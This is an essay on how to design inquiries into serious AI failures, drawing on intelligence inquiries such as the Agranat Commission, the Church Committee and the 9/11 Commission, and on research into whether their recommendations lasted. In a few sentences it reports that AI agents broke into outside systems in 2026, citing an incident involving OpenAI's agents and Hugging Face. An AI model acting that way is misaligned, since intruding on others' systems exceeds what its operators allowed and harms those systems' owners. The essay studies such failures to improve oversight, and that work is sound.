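# Designing inquiries into AI failures: lessons from intelligence reviews

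## What an inquiry is and which intelligence inquiries are compared

An inquiry is a formal investigation, after a failure, into what happened, why, and what should change. Governments hold inquiries into train crashes, fires, disease outbreaks and deaths in custody. They also investigate intelligence failures, in which a country's intelligence agencies miss a threat or report one that does not exist. Inquiries followed the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the discovery that Iraq did not have the weapons of mass destruction that American and British agencies had reported. How to run such an inquiry is now a practical question for artificial intelligence (AI) too. Like intelligence agencies, AI companies work in secret on systems that outsiders struggle to understand, and in 2026 AI agents (models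 that use software tools to carry out tasks) from several of these companies broke into outside systems.

The barrister Jason Beer, whom the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries* treats as the leading British authority, says an inquiry addresses three questions: what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and what can prevent it happening again. An inquiry's terms of reference, the written instructions on what it may examine, can rule out some of these questions. An inquiry may also lack the power to compel, which is the legal authority to force people to hand over evidence or testify, for example by subpoena.

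The simplest kind of inquiry is an internal review, which an organisation runs on itself. For example, according to the US National Security Agency's history *The Investigations* (2021), the US Navy ordered one admiral, Thomas Hart, in February 1944 to collect testimony about Pearl Harbor before it lost witnesses to the war. A legislative committee is further removed from the organisation and usually has subpoena powers, but its members belong to parties that may have a stake in its findings.

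Statutory inquiries take their powers from a law, and a judge often chairs them. Israel's state commissions are a strong example. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *State Commissions of Inquiry*, the government decides to hold one and sets its subject, the president of the Supreme Court picks the members, and a witness who refuses to appear without good reason faces up to two years in prison. Political leaders usually choose the members of an appointed commission themselves, and its powers vary. Britain's preferred form for secret matters is a committee of Privy Counsellors, members of the monarch's formal advisory body who can see classified papers. Such a committee relies on the cooperation of those involved, according to the law firm Covington's guide to British inquiries.

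A standing investigation board is a permanent body that investigates each serious accident in its field. The usual example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). After a plane crash, nobody has to decide whether to investigate or who should do it. *Public inquiries into conflict and security* (Thomas, Tudor and Pennell, 2024) defines a public inquiry more narrowly, as a temporary group that a government creates and makes independent. That definition would exclude both the NTSB and a company's review of itself, though either approach could be used for AI failures.

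### The cases

Political leaders, or military leaders in some of the Pearl Harbor cases, had to decide to hold each of the intelligence inquiries in the table below. No standing board conducted any of them.

| Inquiry | Failure | Who appointed it | Power to compel | What it looked into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor inquiries (US, 1941–46) | Japanese surprise attack, December 1941 | President, army and navy leaders, then Congress | Varied; the congressional committee had it | The facts of the attack, the handling of warnings, and dereliction of duty |
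| Agranat Commission (Israel, 1973–75) | Egyptian and Syrian surprise attack, October 1973 | Government decided; Supreme Court president chose the members | Yes | Intelligence before the war, decisions based on it, and the army's readiness and first operations |
| Church Committee (US, 1975–76) | Alleged abuses by the CIA, FBI and other agencies | Senate | Yes | Illegal or improper intelligence activity, at home and abroad |
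| Franks Committee (UK, 1982–83) | Argentine invasion of the Falkland Islands, April 1982 | Prime minister, after consulting opposition leaders | No | How governments had discharged their responsibilities for the islands before the invasion |
| 9/11 Commission (US, 2002–04) | Al-Qaeda attacks, September 2001 | Congress and president, by law; the president chose the chair and congressional leaders the other members | Yes | The circumstances of the attacks, including intelligence, border control and aviation security |
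| Robb–Silberman Commission (US, 2004–05) | Wrong assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction | President | No | American intelligence on such weapons, in Iraq and elsewhere |
| Butler Review (UK, 2004) | The same wrong assessment in Britain | Prime minister | No | British intelligence on such weapons, and its accuracy on Iraq |
| Chilcot, or Iraq, Inquiry (UK, 2009–16) | Conduct of the Iraq War and its aftermath | Prime minister | No | British decisions and actions from summer 2001 to July 2009 |

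The first row covers a series of investigations into the Pearl Harbor attack. NSA's historians count eight, ending with a joint committee of Congress. Jewell, in *Pearl Harbor Attack*, an online archive of the records, counts nine by including the one that Navy Secretary Frank Knox began two days after the attack. The Church Committee differs from the other inquiries because it dealt mainly with the agencies' wrongdoing and much less with what they had failed to foresee. It is included because it faced the same problem of getting secrets out of the bodies under investigation.

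An inquiry with a "No" in the fourth column may still have had wide access to evidence. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told Parliament that a committee of Privy Counsellors could read Cabinet papers and intelligence reports, many of which the government could not have given to a tribunal or a parliamentary committee, and that witnesses would come by invitation (Hansard (1982), the official record of debates). The Butler Review followed the same procedure, as the foreign secretary's statement in Hansard (2004) confirms.

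The eight well-known cases in the table can help explain how some inquiries got results, but they can't establish how often inquiries in general do. Governments appoint inquiries only when they suspect a scandal, as Thomas and colleagues point out, and each inquiry then studies one failure without comparing it to cases that went well.

### A four-step test of success

Whether an inquiry worked depends on what people wanted from it. Cowie (2022), in *Statutory public inquiries*, repeats a list by the former minister Lord Howe of six purposes: establishing facts, learning from events, catharsis for those involved, reassuring the public, holding people to account, and serving political ends. An inquiry can do well on several of these and leave the organisation exactly as it was. The test here covers only the learning, and it applies to each recommendation separately:

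1. *Accepted.* The government or organisation agreed to it.
2. *Enacted.* Somebody changed the law, office, budget or rule in question.
3. *Still in force about ten years later.* The change outlived the attention that produced it.
4. *Changed performance.* The organisation does its work differently as a result.

A recommendation that gets through all four is a lasting reform.

In Israel, a proposal for an intelligence adviser to the prime minister passed the first two steps but failed the third. The political scientist Ehud Eiran (2017), in *ועדות חקירה של כישלונות מודיעיניים* (in English, "Commissions of Inquiry into Intelligence Failures"), writes that a committee recommended the post in 1963 and Prime Minister Levi Eshkol created it. Isser Harel, a former head of the Mossad, held it for a short time, after which it effectively ceased to exist. After the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission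 recommended the same post, and Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin set it up again.

A reform can also remain in law while changing little in practice. Congress gave the CIA its legal basis in 1947, but *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (Zelikow, 2012) says the agency was still "a shell" when the Korean War began in 1950, and that its main job was collating reports from the State Department and the military. Only the shock of that war turned the CIA into the modern agency.

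Acceptance is the easiest step to count and probably the least informative. The Institute for Government counted 3,175 recommendations from British inquiries between 1990 and 2024. In December 2025 two ministers acknowledged that governments often accept recommendations and then fail to carry them out, according to a summary of their letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from The Rt Hon Sir Alan Campbell MP* (2025). Performance is the hardest step to judge. Surprise attacks are rare, so a decade without one proves little, and how analysts and managers do their daily work is better evidence. No AI recommendation made in 2026 can reach the third step before about 2036, so until then the case for any design of AI inquiry has to rely on older inquiries in other fields.

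### AI failures and the limits of the comparison

A serious AI deployment failure is an event in which an AI model in use causes serious harm, or nearly does, because it acted in ways its operators did not intend or because their safeguards failed. A model counts as in use even if only the company that built it uses it, since an unreleased model set to write code or run experiments can still reach outside systems. Ordinary wrong answers don't count, and neither does bad behaviour in a test that stayed contained, but a test that reaches other people's systems does. The main example is the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

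Intelligence inquiries may offer lessons for AI inquiries partly because both involve secrets. Intelligence agencies protect their sources and methods, while AI companies protect their models, training methods, customers' data and any security holes that an incident exposed. Somebody independent therefore has to see material that the public can't, and somebody has to decide what to cut from the published report. Thatcher kept the right to delete passages from the Franks Committee's report, but only to protect national security or international relations, and she promised to consult the chairman about each deletion.

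The other similarity is that the people who understand the evidence tend to come from the body under investigation, or one close to it. Agranat's five-member commission included two former chiefs of staff of the army whose failure it was examining, according to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. To avoid this problem, Thatcher staffed the Franks Committee with Home Office officials who were used to handling intelligence but had no connection with the foreign or defence ministries. An AI inquiry needs people who can work out why a model did what it did, and it may be hard to find many who have never worked for a leading AI company.

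The comparison is imperfect because AI companies are private. A prime minister can decide to give a committee access to government departments' files, but no minister can do the same with a company's servers. A bill before Parliament, known as the Hillsborough Law, may widen this gap. It would oblige public bodies and officials to assist inquiries, including those that ministers set up without statutory powers, but the Institute for Government notes that the duty would not extend to other organisations. One advantage of investigating a company's failure is that the government has less to hide, unless it depends on that company's products. When a government investigates its own intelligence agencies, it is partly investigating itself, and has reasons to go slowly or to avoid examining ministers' conduct.

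The comparison is also weaker because companies replace AI systems within months. Completed British inquiries launched since 1990 have taken just over three years on average, and Chilcot's took almost seven from launch to publication, according to the dates in Access to Law's *Iraq Inquiry*. The Agranat Commission published its first report in a little over four months, but even in that time a company can retire the model that failed. Israeli military intelligence, by contrast, was recognisably the same organisation in 1974 as in 1973. Recommendations about how a company tests, monitors and restricts its models are therefore more likely to last than recommendations about a particular model, which will probably be out of date on publication.

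### Timing, purpose and process

Eiran first published his framework for comparing these inquiries in English, in *The Three Tensions of Investigating Intelligence Failures* (2016). He argues that anyone investigating an intelligence failure faces difficult choices about when to hold the inquiry, what purpose it should serve and how to treat witnesses, and that each option has a real drawback.

Most Israeli and US governments have set up inquiries quickly. The Agranat Commission began work about six weeks after the 1973 attack. A prompt inquiry shows the public that somebody is in control, and lets political leaders impose change on the agencies from outside. But leaders who fear the findings prefer to wait. Eiran writes that President Roosevelt put off a congressional investigation of Pearl Harbor because he feared the political damage before the 1944 election. The US Senate writes only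 that Congress postponed it while the country was at war, and both the election and the war may have been reasons. More than two years after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli government had set up no commission. It said it could not investigate during a war, although the Israel Democracy Institute notes that the army and the State Comptroller were both doing so.

Intelligence agencies often favour delaying an inquiry. After the 1973 war, Shlomo Gazit, the new head of Israeli military intelligence, thought he had to rebuild the battered organisation before thoroughly examining its failure. Waiting also lets investigators speak more freely once the secret sources are no longer active. The last official review of Pearl Harbor reported in 1995, 54 years after the attack. The case for delay is weaker for AI because, while old government papers are kept in archives, logs and superseded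 models may be gone within months unless somebody orders the company to keep them.

Inquiries face a tension over purpose, between assigning blame and learning lessons. Looking for culprits rests on the assumption that careless officials caused the failure and that punishing them will make their successors more careful, while looking for lessons rests on the assumption that the trouble lay in structures and procedures. The 9/11 Commission declared in its report that it was not out to assign individual blame, whereas Congress's Pearl Harbor investigators did examine negligence. The public may see an inquiry's purpose differently from its sponsors. During the 1973 war, Prime Minister Golda Meir told her ministers that there would be an investigation in due course but that "heads would not roll", yet the Israeli public came to see the Agranat Commission as a kind of trial. Politicians can also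 exploit the choice by designing a blame-seeking inquiry so that only soldiers are exposed to it, as Eiran sees in some of the Pearl Harbor investigations.

An inquiry's purpose usually determines its process. A quasi-judicial inquiry resembles a court, where judges preside and witnesses who fear incriminating themselves have lawyers. A collaborative inquiry is less formal, and its investigators try to make it safe for people to describe their own mistakes. Eiran's example of a collaborative inquiry is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which promised members of the security services immunity from prosecution, even for very grave acts, if they told everything they knew. He worries that court-like procedure encourages witnesses to offer whatever information shifts blame away from them, which distorts the explanation of why the failure happened. Sir John Chilcot took a similar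 view when he launched the Iraq Inquiry, saying that it was "not a court of law" and would hear from witnesses directly instead of through lawyers.

The weakness of the collaborative approach is that witnesses can refuse to cooperate. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* reproduces the committee's proposed compromise, which is that ministers should consider starting an inquiry without statutory powers and adding them if witnesses hold back. Ministers have converted inquiries this way before, including the one into the Post Office's faulty Horizon computer system. The possibility of a switch would probably matter more to a private AI company than it did to the officials who appeared before Butler, whose government had promised full cooperation from the start.

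## The case that inquiries can produce lasting reform

After a disaster, politicians often agree that something has to change but not on what. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama argues that an inquiry can help them agree. If respected people from rival parties study the failure and all sign the same report, their proposals become a focal point, an option that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. A president or legislator can then back the proposals without seeming to give in to the other side. On this view, the government's reasons for appointing the inquiry don't matter much. Tama even thinks that panels appointed to deflect political pressure tend to change more than panels appointed to promote a policy, because they can use a crisis to press for reform.

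Few people in Washington expect commissions to produce lasting reform. Tama retells a joke by Lloyd Cutler, White House counsel under presidents Carter and Clinton, about a retiring president who leaves his successor three envelopes of advice, one for each crisis. The advice is to blame your predecessor, then to appoint a commission, and finally to prepare three envelopes.

### The Church Committee's reforms

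The Church Committee is probably the American inquiry whose reforms have lasted longest. The Senate set it up in January 1975, after newspaper reports that the CIA had spied on American citizens. Senator Frank Church and his colleagues found that the CIA had opened Americans' letters and plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams. Congress had barely supervised any of this, and presidents had set the agencies few clear limits.

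Before the Church Committee's investigation, a handful of senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees oversaw the CIA, often informally. The committee's final report, in April 1976, recommended a permanent intelligence committee, and the Senate voted to create one the next month. The House followed in July 1977, although it had voted to keep its own investigation's report secret. Both committees still exist. Oversight can still fail, as it did when the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran in 1985 and 1986 without telling either committee. But the committees' members have access to classified information, their own staff and a duty to ask questions, so it is harder for an administration to hide something from them than it was under the informal system.

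The committee's findings on telegrams and wiretaps helped bring about the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which requires the government to get an order from a special court before it taps phones in the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The Supreme Court had also raised the issue in 1972, when it required warrants for wiretaps against domestic threats but left the question of foreign threats undecided. FISA is still in force, though Congress has amended it heavily. After 9/11, President George W. Bush had the NSA intercept some international communications without going to the court. The *New York Times* exposed the programme in 2005. The administration then brought it under the court, and in 2008 Congress rewrote the law to allow much of it. For surveillance aimed at foreigners abroad, the court now approves general procedures instead of individual targets.

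President Gerald Ford banned political assassination by executive order in February 1976, three months after the committee published its findings on the plots. Reagan's 1981 version is still in force. The ban is weaker than the committee wanted, because Congress never passed the statute the senators asked for and any president can revoke an executive order. Since 2001, administrations of both parties have also argued that killing terrorists in self-defence isn't assassination, so the ban has not stopped drone strikes on named individuals.

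All of these changes have lasted far longer than the ten years that the third step of the test requires. The congressional committees have probably lasted best, perhaps because they have budgets, and members and staff who would object if anybody tried to abolish them, whereas a ban in an executive order has no such defenders.

### How the 9/11 Commission's proposals became law

In December 2002, a joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees reported on the 9/11 attacks. Its first recommendation was to create a director of national intelligence (DNI) to lead all the US intelligence agencies. At the time, the director of the CIA held that role on paper while also running the CIA. Congress did not act on the recommendation. In July 2004, the 9/11 Commission recommended a similar post, along with a national counterterrorism center where analysts from different agencies would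 share information. Congress created both that December in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act.

Unlike the joint inquiry, the 9/11 Commission was unanimous. Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) point out in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews of Tama's book, that some members of the joint inquiry wrote harsh dissents and that the public took little interest in its proposals. The 9/11 Commission could easily have split too, since it had five Republicans and five Democrats and reported in the middle of a presidential campaign.

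In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), Tama partly attributes the commissioners' agreement to the time they spent together in private. Slade Gorton, a Republican former senator, recalled that over 18 months "the associations inside the group became more important than those outside". When Bush's attorney general, John Ashcroft, blamed the Democratic commissioner Jamie Gorelick for failed counterterrorism policies under Clinton, the Republican commissioners were among her strongest defenders. Gorton and others decided not to write minority opinions, which would have weakened the report. They also had less to gain from dissent than serving members of Congress, who can win publicity from it.

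The commissioners reached agreement partly by compromising on the design. According to Zelikow, the commission's executive director, his staff wanted Congress to give the intelligence budget directly to the new director, while the commissioners leaned towards a weaker office that would oversee agencies still housed in their own departments. Commissioner John Lehman, a friend of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, worked through a draft with one of Rumsfeld's senior aides in the hope that the Pentagon would accept it. Zelikow combined the competing ideas into the final text, but Rumsfeld still fought the plan.

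Victims' relatives had campaigned for a commission when the Bush administration opposed one, and after it reported they lobbied Congress to pass the bill. The election also helped. Bush's opponent, John Kerry, had already endorsed the commission's proposals. Bush resisted the changes at first, but he endorsed a DNI on 2 August, less than two weeks after the report came out.

The approaching election was not enough to get the bill through, however. By late October, House and Senate negotiators were deadlocked. Zelikow urged the bill's allies to give way on the director's budget powers and take what they could get before polling day, since he expected the commission's influence to fade afterwards. His advice infuriated some of them, and they refused to compromise. The bill survived because Bush, once re-elected, made it his first priority for the last weeks of that Congress.

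Neither proposal was new. A 1971 report by President Nixon's budget office had raised the idea of a DNI, and Zelikow himself had suggested something like the counterterrorism center in a 1998 article with Ashton Carter and John Deutch. He quotes the historian Ernest May's remark that "Washington teems with solutions in search of problems". Tama accepts that commissions mostly recycle other people's ideas, but thinks a unanimous bipartisan panel can win an old idea support it never had before. The fate of the DNI proposal in 2002 and 2004 fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because by 2004 Congress was also reacting to the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

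By the end of 2014, the DNI and the center had both existed for ten years. In 2012 Zelikow called the center an important innovation and thought the reforms had connected foreign and domestic intelligence, though central management had improved less than he had hoped. But he was judging his own work, and Neary (2010), in *Intelligence Reform, 2001–2009*, had found the agencies "fundamentally unreformed".

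### Quieter changes after the Iraq failure

Bush appointed the Robb–Silberman Commission in February 2004, days after his chief weapons inspector in Iraq told Congress that there had probably been no stockpiles to find. According to Tama, Bush mainly wanted to defuse the issue before the election, and Democrats complained that the commission could not examine how the White House had used the intelligence. Expectations were low, but in March 2005 the members delivered a unanimous report with 74 proposals, and the White House followed up on all of them. Bush told the agency heads to report their plans for each proposal to his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, who met with them often to press for the proposals they were resisting.

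Within a year the FBI had combined its intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism work in a national security branch, a change its director, Robert Mueller, had opposed. The Justice Department also had a new national security division. A senior FBI official told Tama that the bureau had not wanted to reorganise and did so because the commission prompted Bush to insist. The official had no reason to flatter the commission, so this is better evidence than praise from a commissioner. In a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama adds that presidents can use commissions to assert power over their own agencies. An AI inquiry with equally good proposals might change a private company much less, because the company doesn't take orders from a president.

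Other changes concerned how analysts write. Before the Iraq war, American analysts had presented shaky conclusions as firm ones and relied on an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whose claims about mobile weapons laboratories were false. In Britain, the Butler Review found that the government's public dossier on Iraqi weapons had not made clear how limited the intelligence was.

In 2007 the DNI's office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for analysis. Analysts now have to describe how good their sources are, say how uncertain their judgments are and why, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, and point out where a judgment differs from earlier ones. A companion directive covers how to cite sources. National intelligence estimates, the agencies' most formal joint assessments, also began to present disagreements more prominently. In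 the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's doubts about reported uranium deals in Africa had appeared in an annex.

After the Butler Review, Britain created a professional head of intelligence analysis, who sets standards and training for analysts across government. That office later produced a scale that assigns probabilities to words such as "likely", and the 2015 revision of Directive 203 contains a similar one.

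| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
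| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% or more |

Without such a scale, one minister can read "likely" as slightly better than even and another as close to certain.

The two inquiries deserve only part of the credit for these standards. Tama lists them among the reforms that Robb–Silberman influenced, but the 2004 Act had already required the DNI to have someone check the quality of analysis, and the British scale came years after Butler. Much also depended on the officials who carried out the reforms. *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) gives a central role to Thomas Fingar, the first deputy DNI for analysis. Zelikow likewise thought that American analysis had improved more because of how officials implemented the legislation than because of the legislation itself.

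Whether a reform lasts seems to depend less on how modest it is than on whether anybody powerful wants to reverse it. There is some evidence that modest standards outlast reorganisations. Directive 203 has been in force for nearly two decades. On Robb–Silberman's advice the DNI also appointed "mission managers", each overseeing all intelligence work on a subject such as North Korea or Iran, but a later DNI replaced them with a different set of managers after about five years. Yet bigger changes have lasted too, including the Justice Department's national security division and the congressional committees of the 1970s. Standards have an advantage because they take no staff or budget from anyone, but agencies can easily follow them on paper only. The agencies' own checks on compliance are mostly secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Directive 203 passes the fourth step of the test.

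An AI inquiry could recommend something similar for the safety reports that companies publish about their models. A company would have to state how confident it is that a model is safe to release, what evidence supports that judgment, and where its staff disagreed.

### Which commissions had influence

Three or four successes could be flukes, so Tama also studied all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Tama counted only panels that were temporary and purely advisory, included at least one private citizen, and had a deadline of no more than four years.

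Tama measured influence in two ways, according to Holsti and colleagues. The first was whether the government adopted the commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. For the second, he interviewed 209 people, including commissioners, their staff and government officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median commission scored 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

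In the book's statistical chapter, *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama finds evidence that commissions have more influence when they respond to a crisis, when the executive branch sets them up, and when their mandate is narrow. Of the three, crisis mattered most. In January 2001, for example, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. Hardly anyone paid attention until after 9/11, when Congress used the proposal as the basis for a new department.

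Tama explains the effects of mandate and appointing body mainly by speed and agreement. A president can appoint a panel faster than Congress can, and the president's appointees tend to be less divided. A panel with a narrow question can more easily agree on an answer and finish before politicians lose interest. Looking at good practice abroad, the Institute for Government (2025) reached the related conclusion that governments there pay more attention to an inquiry's purpose when they set it up. Tama argues that unanimity matters because it shows politicians that people on both sides can accept the proposals. But more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied were unanimous, so unanimity alone can't explain why a few did so much better than the rest.

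The 9/11 Commission fits the theory poorly, since Congress created it by law and gave it a very broad mandate. Tama responds that how a panel works matters as well as how it is set up. He also thinks commissions get their influence more from political standing than from expertise.

The influence scores are rough. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers in the roundtable by Holsti and colleagues, notes that they are based on two to twenty interviews per commission, with a median of six. He worked for the Aspin–Brown Commission, which reviewed the intelligence agencies in the mid-1990s and scored 2.78. A commission on terrorism under Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although a year and a half later the government had adopted none of its main recommendations. Johnson credits Aspin–Brown with useful changes inside the agencies that outsiders would not notice. Tama replies that the officials he interviewed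 would have taken such changes into account. Johnson is not neutral about his own commission, but the Bremer score does look odd.

A more serious limitation is that Tama counts a commission as influential once the government adopts its proposals, whether or not they work. This measure covers only the first two steps of the test. He argues that commissions can't be responsible for what happens after adoption, because most have disbanded before anybody implements their ideas. That is fair to the commissioners, but it leaves open whether their reforms lasted. The political scientist Amy Zegart counted only recommendations that agencies had implemented, which helps explain why she reached a gloomier view of the intelligence commissions of the 1990s. She was also studying a decade without a major crisis.

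### Reforms that faced a second disaster

Inquiries outside the field of intelligence provide better evidence on performance. In *Policy learning and the public inquiry*, Stark (2019) chose four inquiries into disasters that were later followed by a similar emergency, so that he could see whether the reforms had helped. The inquiries covered the 2003 SARS outbreak in Canada, the 2007 floods in Britain, the 2009 bushfires in Victoria, Australia, and the 2010 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. Stark conducted 100 interviews with inquiry staff, ministers, officials, emergency workers and outside experts. He counted a lesson as learned only if interviewees traced it to the inquiry and connected it to a change in policy, and he then looked for supporting documents.

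All four inquiries had led to new tools that people later used:

- After the British floods, the weather service and the Environment Agency set up a joint Flood Forecasting Centre. In the winter of 2013–14 it warned of a dangerous storm before the storm had formed.
- Victoria overhauled its bushfire warnings. In 2015 a fire destroyed 116 houses around Wye River, but everybody got out. The 2009 fires had killed 173 people.
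- New Zealand adopted a standard system for inspecting buildings after earthquakes, and inspectors in Wellington used it after a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in 2016.
- Ontario replaced a system of tracking infections with sticky notes on walls, and had much better surveillance when swine flu arrived in 2009.

The inquiries also got separate organisations to work together. One Environment Agency official doubted that the forecasting centre would have existed if his agency and the weather service had each reviewed the floods on their own, as they normally would. An inquiry could also bring companies together after an AI incident that involves more than one of them, since each company's internal review is likely to focus on its own systems.

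The inquiries rarely changed the values behind a policy. Stark found only two clear cases where they did. Victoria made protecting life its top priority in a fire, and Ontario's health system adopted the principle of acting against a new disease before the evidence on it is complete. He thinks this was partly deliberate, because inquiry staff wanted recommendations that officials could carry out and so avoided proposals likely to start a political fight. The secretary of the British floods review described the aim as "how do we make it impossible for them to say no?", and his team costed its proposals and wrote a guide to implementing them. An AI inquiry that copied this approach might do well at fixing a company's monitoring tools but badly at changing how it weighs safety against speed.

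Most of Stark's interviewees had worked on the inquiries or implemented their recommendations, which gave them a reason to call the results a success, although he checked their accounts with independent experts. The second disasters also came within about six years of each report. Ontario's later experience suggests that a reform can work well in the first crisis after an inquiry and be gone by the next. In 2021 an independent commission on COVID-19 in the province's care homes found that Ontario had let much of the emergency stockpile it built up after SARS expire.

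In *Left on the shelf*, Stark (2020) used inquiries in the same four countries to test the common explanation that recommendations fail mainly because of hostile politicians. He found several other reasons and doesn't think hostility is the main one. This is fairly good news for people who design inquiries, because they can do more about an impractical recommendation than about a hostile minister.

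### Would the crisis have been enough?

A crisis makes governments more likely both to hold an inquiry and to change things, so the crisis alone may explain reform that follows an inquiry. Congress passed the Patriot Act, a major expansion of counterterrorism powers, within seven weeks of 9/11 and without any commission. Tama's statistics can't show whether commissions add to the effect of a crisis, because his data set contains only commissions and leaves out crises that no commission followed. Even if crises caused all the reform and commissions had no effect, commissions that followed a crisis would still look more influential than the others.

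Governments also choose which failures to investigate. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the shadow of blame*, which uses British data, treats the appointment of an inquiry as a political decision by people whose careers may depend on what it finds. These choices could make inquiries look more powerful than they are, if governments that already intend to reform appoint them to build support, or less powerful, if governments that hope to avoid reform appoint them to buy time.

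The best evidence that inquiries themselves make a difference comes from tracing individual reforms. One example is the FBI's reorganisation, which an FBI official admitted the bureau made against its will. Another, less clear example is the DNI proposal, which failed in 2002 and passed in 2004. The crisis may explain why Bush had to do something about intelligence in 2005, but not why he overruled Mueller on a plan that, according to a senior administration official, the White House had not considered until the commission proposed it.

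## The case that inquiries misdiagnose failures and their recommendations fade

In December 2002 Senator Richard Shelby, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote that the road to intelligence reform was "littered with the carcasses of forgotten studies and ignored reports". Congress did pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act two years later, an outcome that The American Interest's *Blinking Red* (2014) calls improbable. Sceptics about inquiries argue, as Shelby did, that most recommendations come to nothing. They also argue that inquiries often misread the failure, in which case even a reform that survives may fix the wrong thing.

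### What became of 340 recommendations

*Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) provides the most thorough evidence that recommendations fade. To find out why the CIA and FBI had adapted so badly to terrorism after the Cold War, Zegart began by cataloguing the advice they had received. Between 1991 and 2001, twelve unclassified studies examined the CIA, the FBI, American intelligence as a whole or counterterrorism. Their sponsors included high-profile commissions, government bodies and the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The studies made more than 500 recommendations, including 340 about the intelligence agencies. Zegart spent two years finding out what had happened to each of those 340.

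By 11 September 2001, 268 of the recommendations (79%) had led to no action. The government had fully implemented only 35, about a tenth, and most of those called for more study of the problem, according to *9/11*, a blog post about the book (Zegart 2007). So about nine in ten did not fully pass the second step of the test, enactment, and could not be judged on whether they lasted ten years.

One of Zegart's three reasons is that the agencies themselves resisted change, because their habits and promotion systems favored the old way of working. One official described the FBI's attitude to computers as "real men don't type". The bureau formally made terrorism its top priority in 1998, yet three years later only 6% of its staff worked on it, and new agents got more time for holidays than for counterterrorism training.

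Politicians had little to gain from forcing the agencies to change. Few voters care how the CIA is organised, and a president who tried to reorganise intelligence would have had to fight the Pentagon, which controls most of the intelligence budget. Power in American government is also so divided that opponents of a reform get many chances to stop it. Forty-six agencies shared responsibility for counterterrorism before 9/11 without a common strategy or budget, and several congressional committees stood to lose authority if those agencies were combined.

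Divided power should matter less at an AI company, where a chief executive can order changes that would take Congress years. The other two obstacles could be just as serious as they are for intelligence reform. Staff whose promotion depends on releasing models quickly have a reason to resist new checks, and customers may be no more interested in how a company tests its models than voters are in how the CIA is organised.

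Other evidence suggests the 1990s were not unusual. Neary, who worked in the DNI's office, counts 14 studies of the intelligence agencies in their first 60 years, most of which led to little change. He says many professionals watched the reform debate after 9/11 with "detached bemusement" because they expected it to change little too. The Robb–Silberman Commission complained in 2005 that the agencies had "an almost perfect record of resisting external recommendations".

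### Were the recommendations any good?

The political scientists Joshua Rovner and Austin Long challenged Zegart in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), an exchange of letters in the journal *International Security*. They doubted that the agencies had suffered the "adaptation failure" she described. Their main objection is that the share of recommendations adopted is a poor measure of adaptation, because it assumes the recommendations were good. Zegart would count an agency's rejection of bad advice as a failure. An agency can also adapt without outside advice, as the CIA did in 1996 when it set up a unit to track Osama bin Laden.

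Zegart has a partial answer. She found that 84% of the recommendations dealt with four problems: poor information sharing, agencies that could not work as a team, weak priorities and too few human sources. The 9/11 Commission and the congressional joint inquiry later identified the same four. The CIA had created a new office, the bin Laden unit, but some of its staff kept their old habits. One CIA employee told congressional investigators that it was "not incumbent" on the unit's staff to put suspected terrorists on the State Department's watch list.

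The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. "Information sharing" is a very broad category, and a study can identify the right problem but propose a useless remedy. The later investigators also knew the earlier studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Zegart's count has other limits. It leaves out at least six classified reports, which the agencies may have treated differently. It gives a proposal to reorganise the whole intelligence system the same weight as a request for another study. It also stops on the day of the attacks, so the Hart–Rudman Commission's final proposals had less than nine months to take effect. Some of the 268 recommendations probably needed a crisis to be adopted, as Hart–Rudman's homeland security agency did, but adopting them afterwards was too late if the studies were meant to prevent that crisis.

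The catalogue shows that studies in quiet times rarely get governments to act, which is a narrower claim than sceptics sometimes make. The agencies might not have stopped the hijackers even if they had followed the advice, and Zegart herself writes that nobody will ever know whether they could have prevented the attacks.

### How post-mortems go wrong

Critics of Zegart's book also accused her of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. She replied that the warnings were on record before the attacks. The CIA's director had publicly listed terrorism among the top threats to the country every year since 1994, and President Clinton had mentioned it in every State of the Union address over the same period. This is good evidence that officials knew about the general threat, but weaker evidence for any claim about what would have stopped a particular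 plot.

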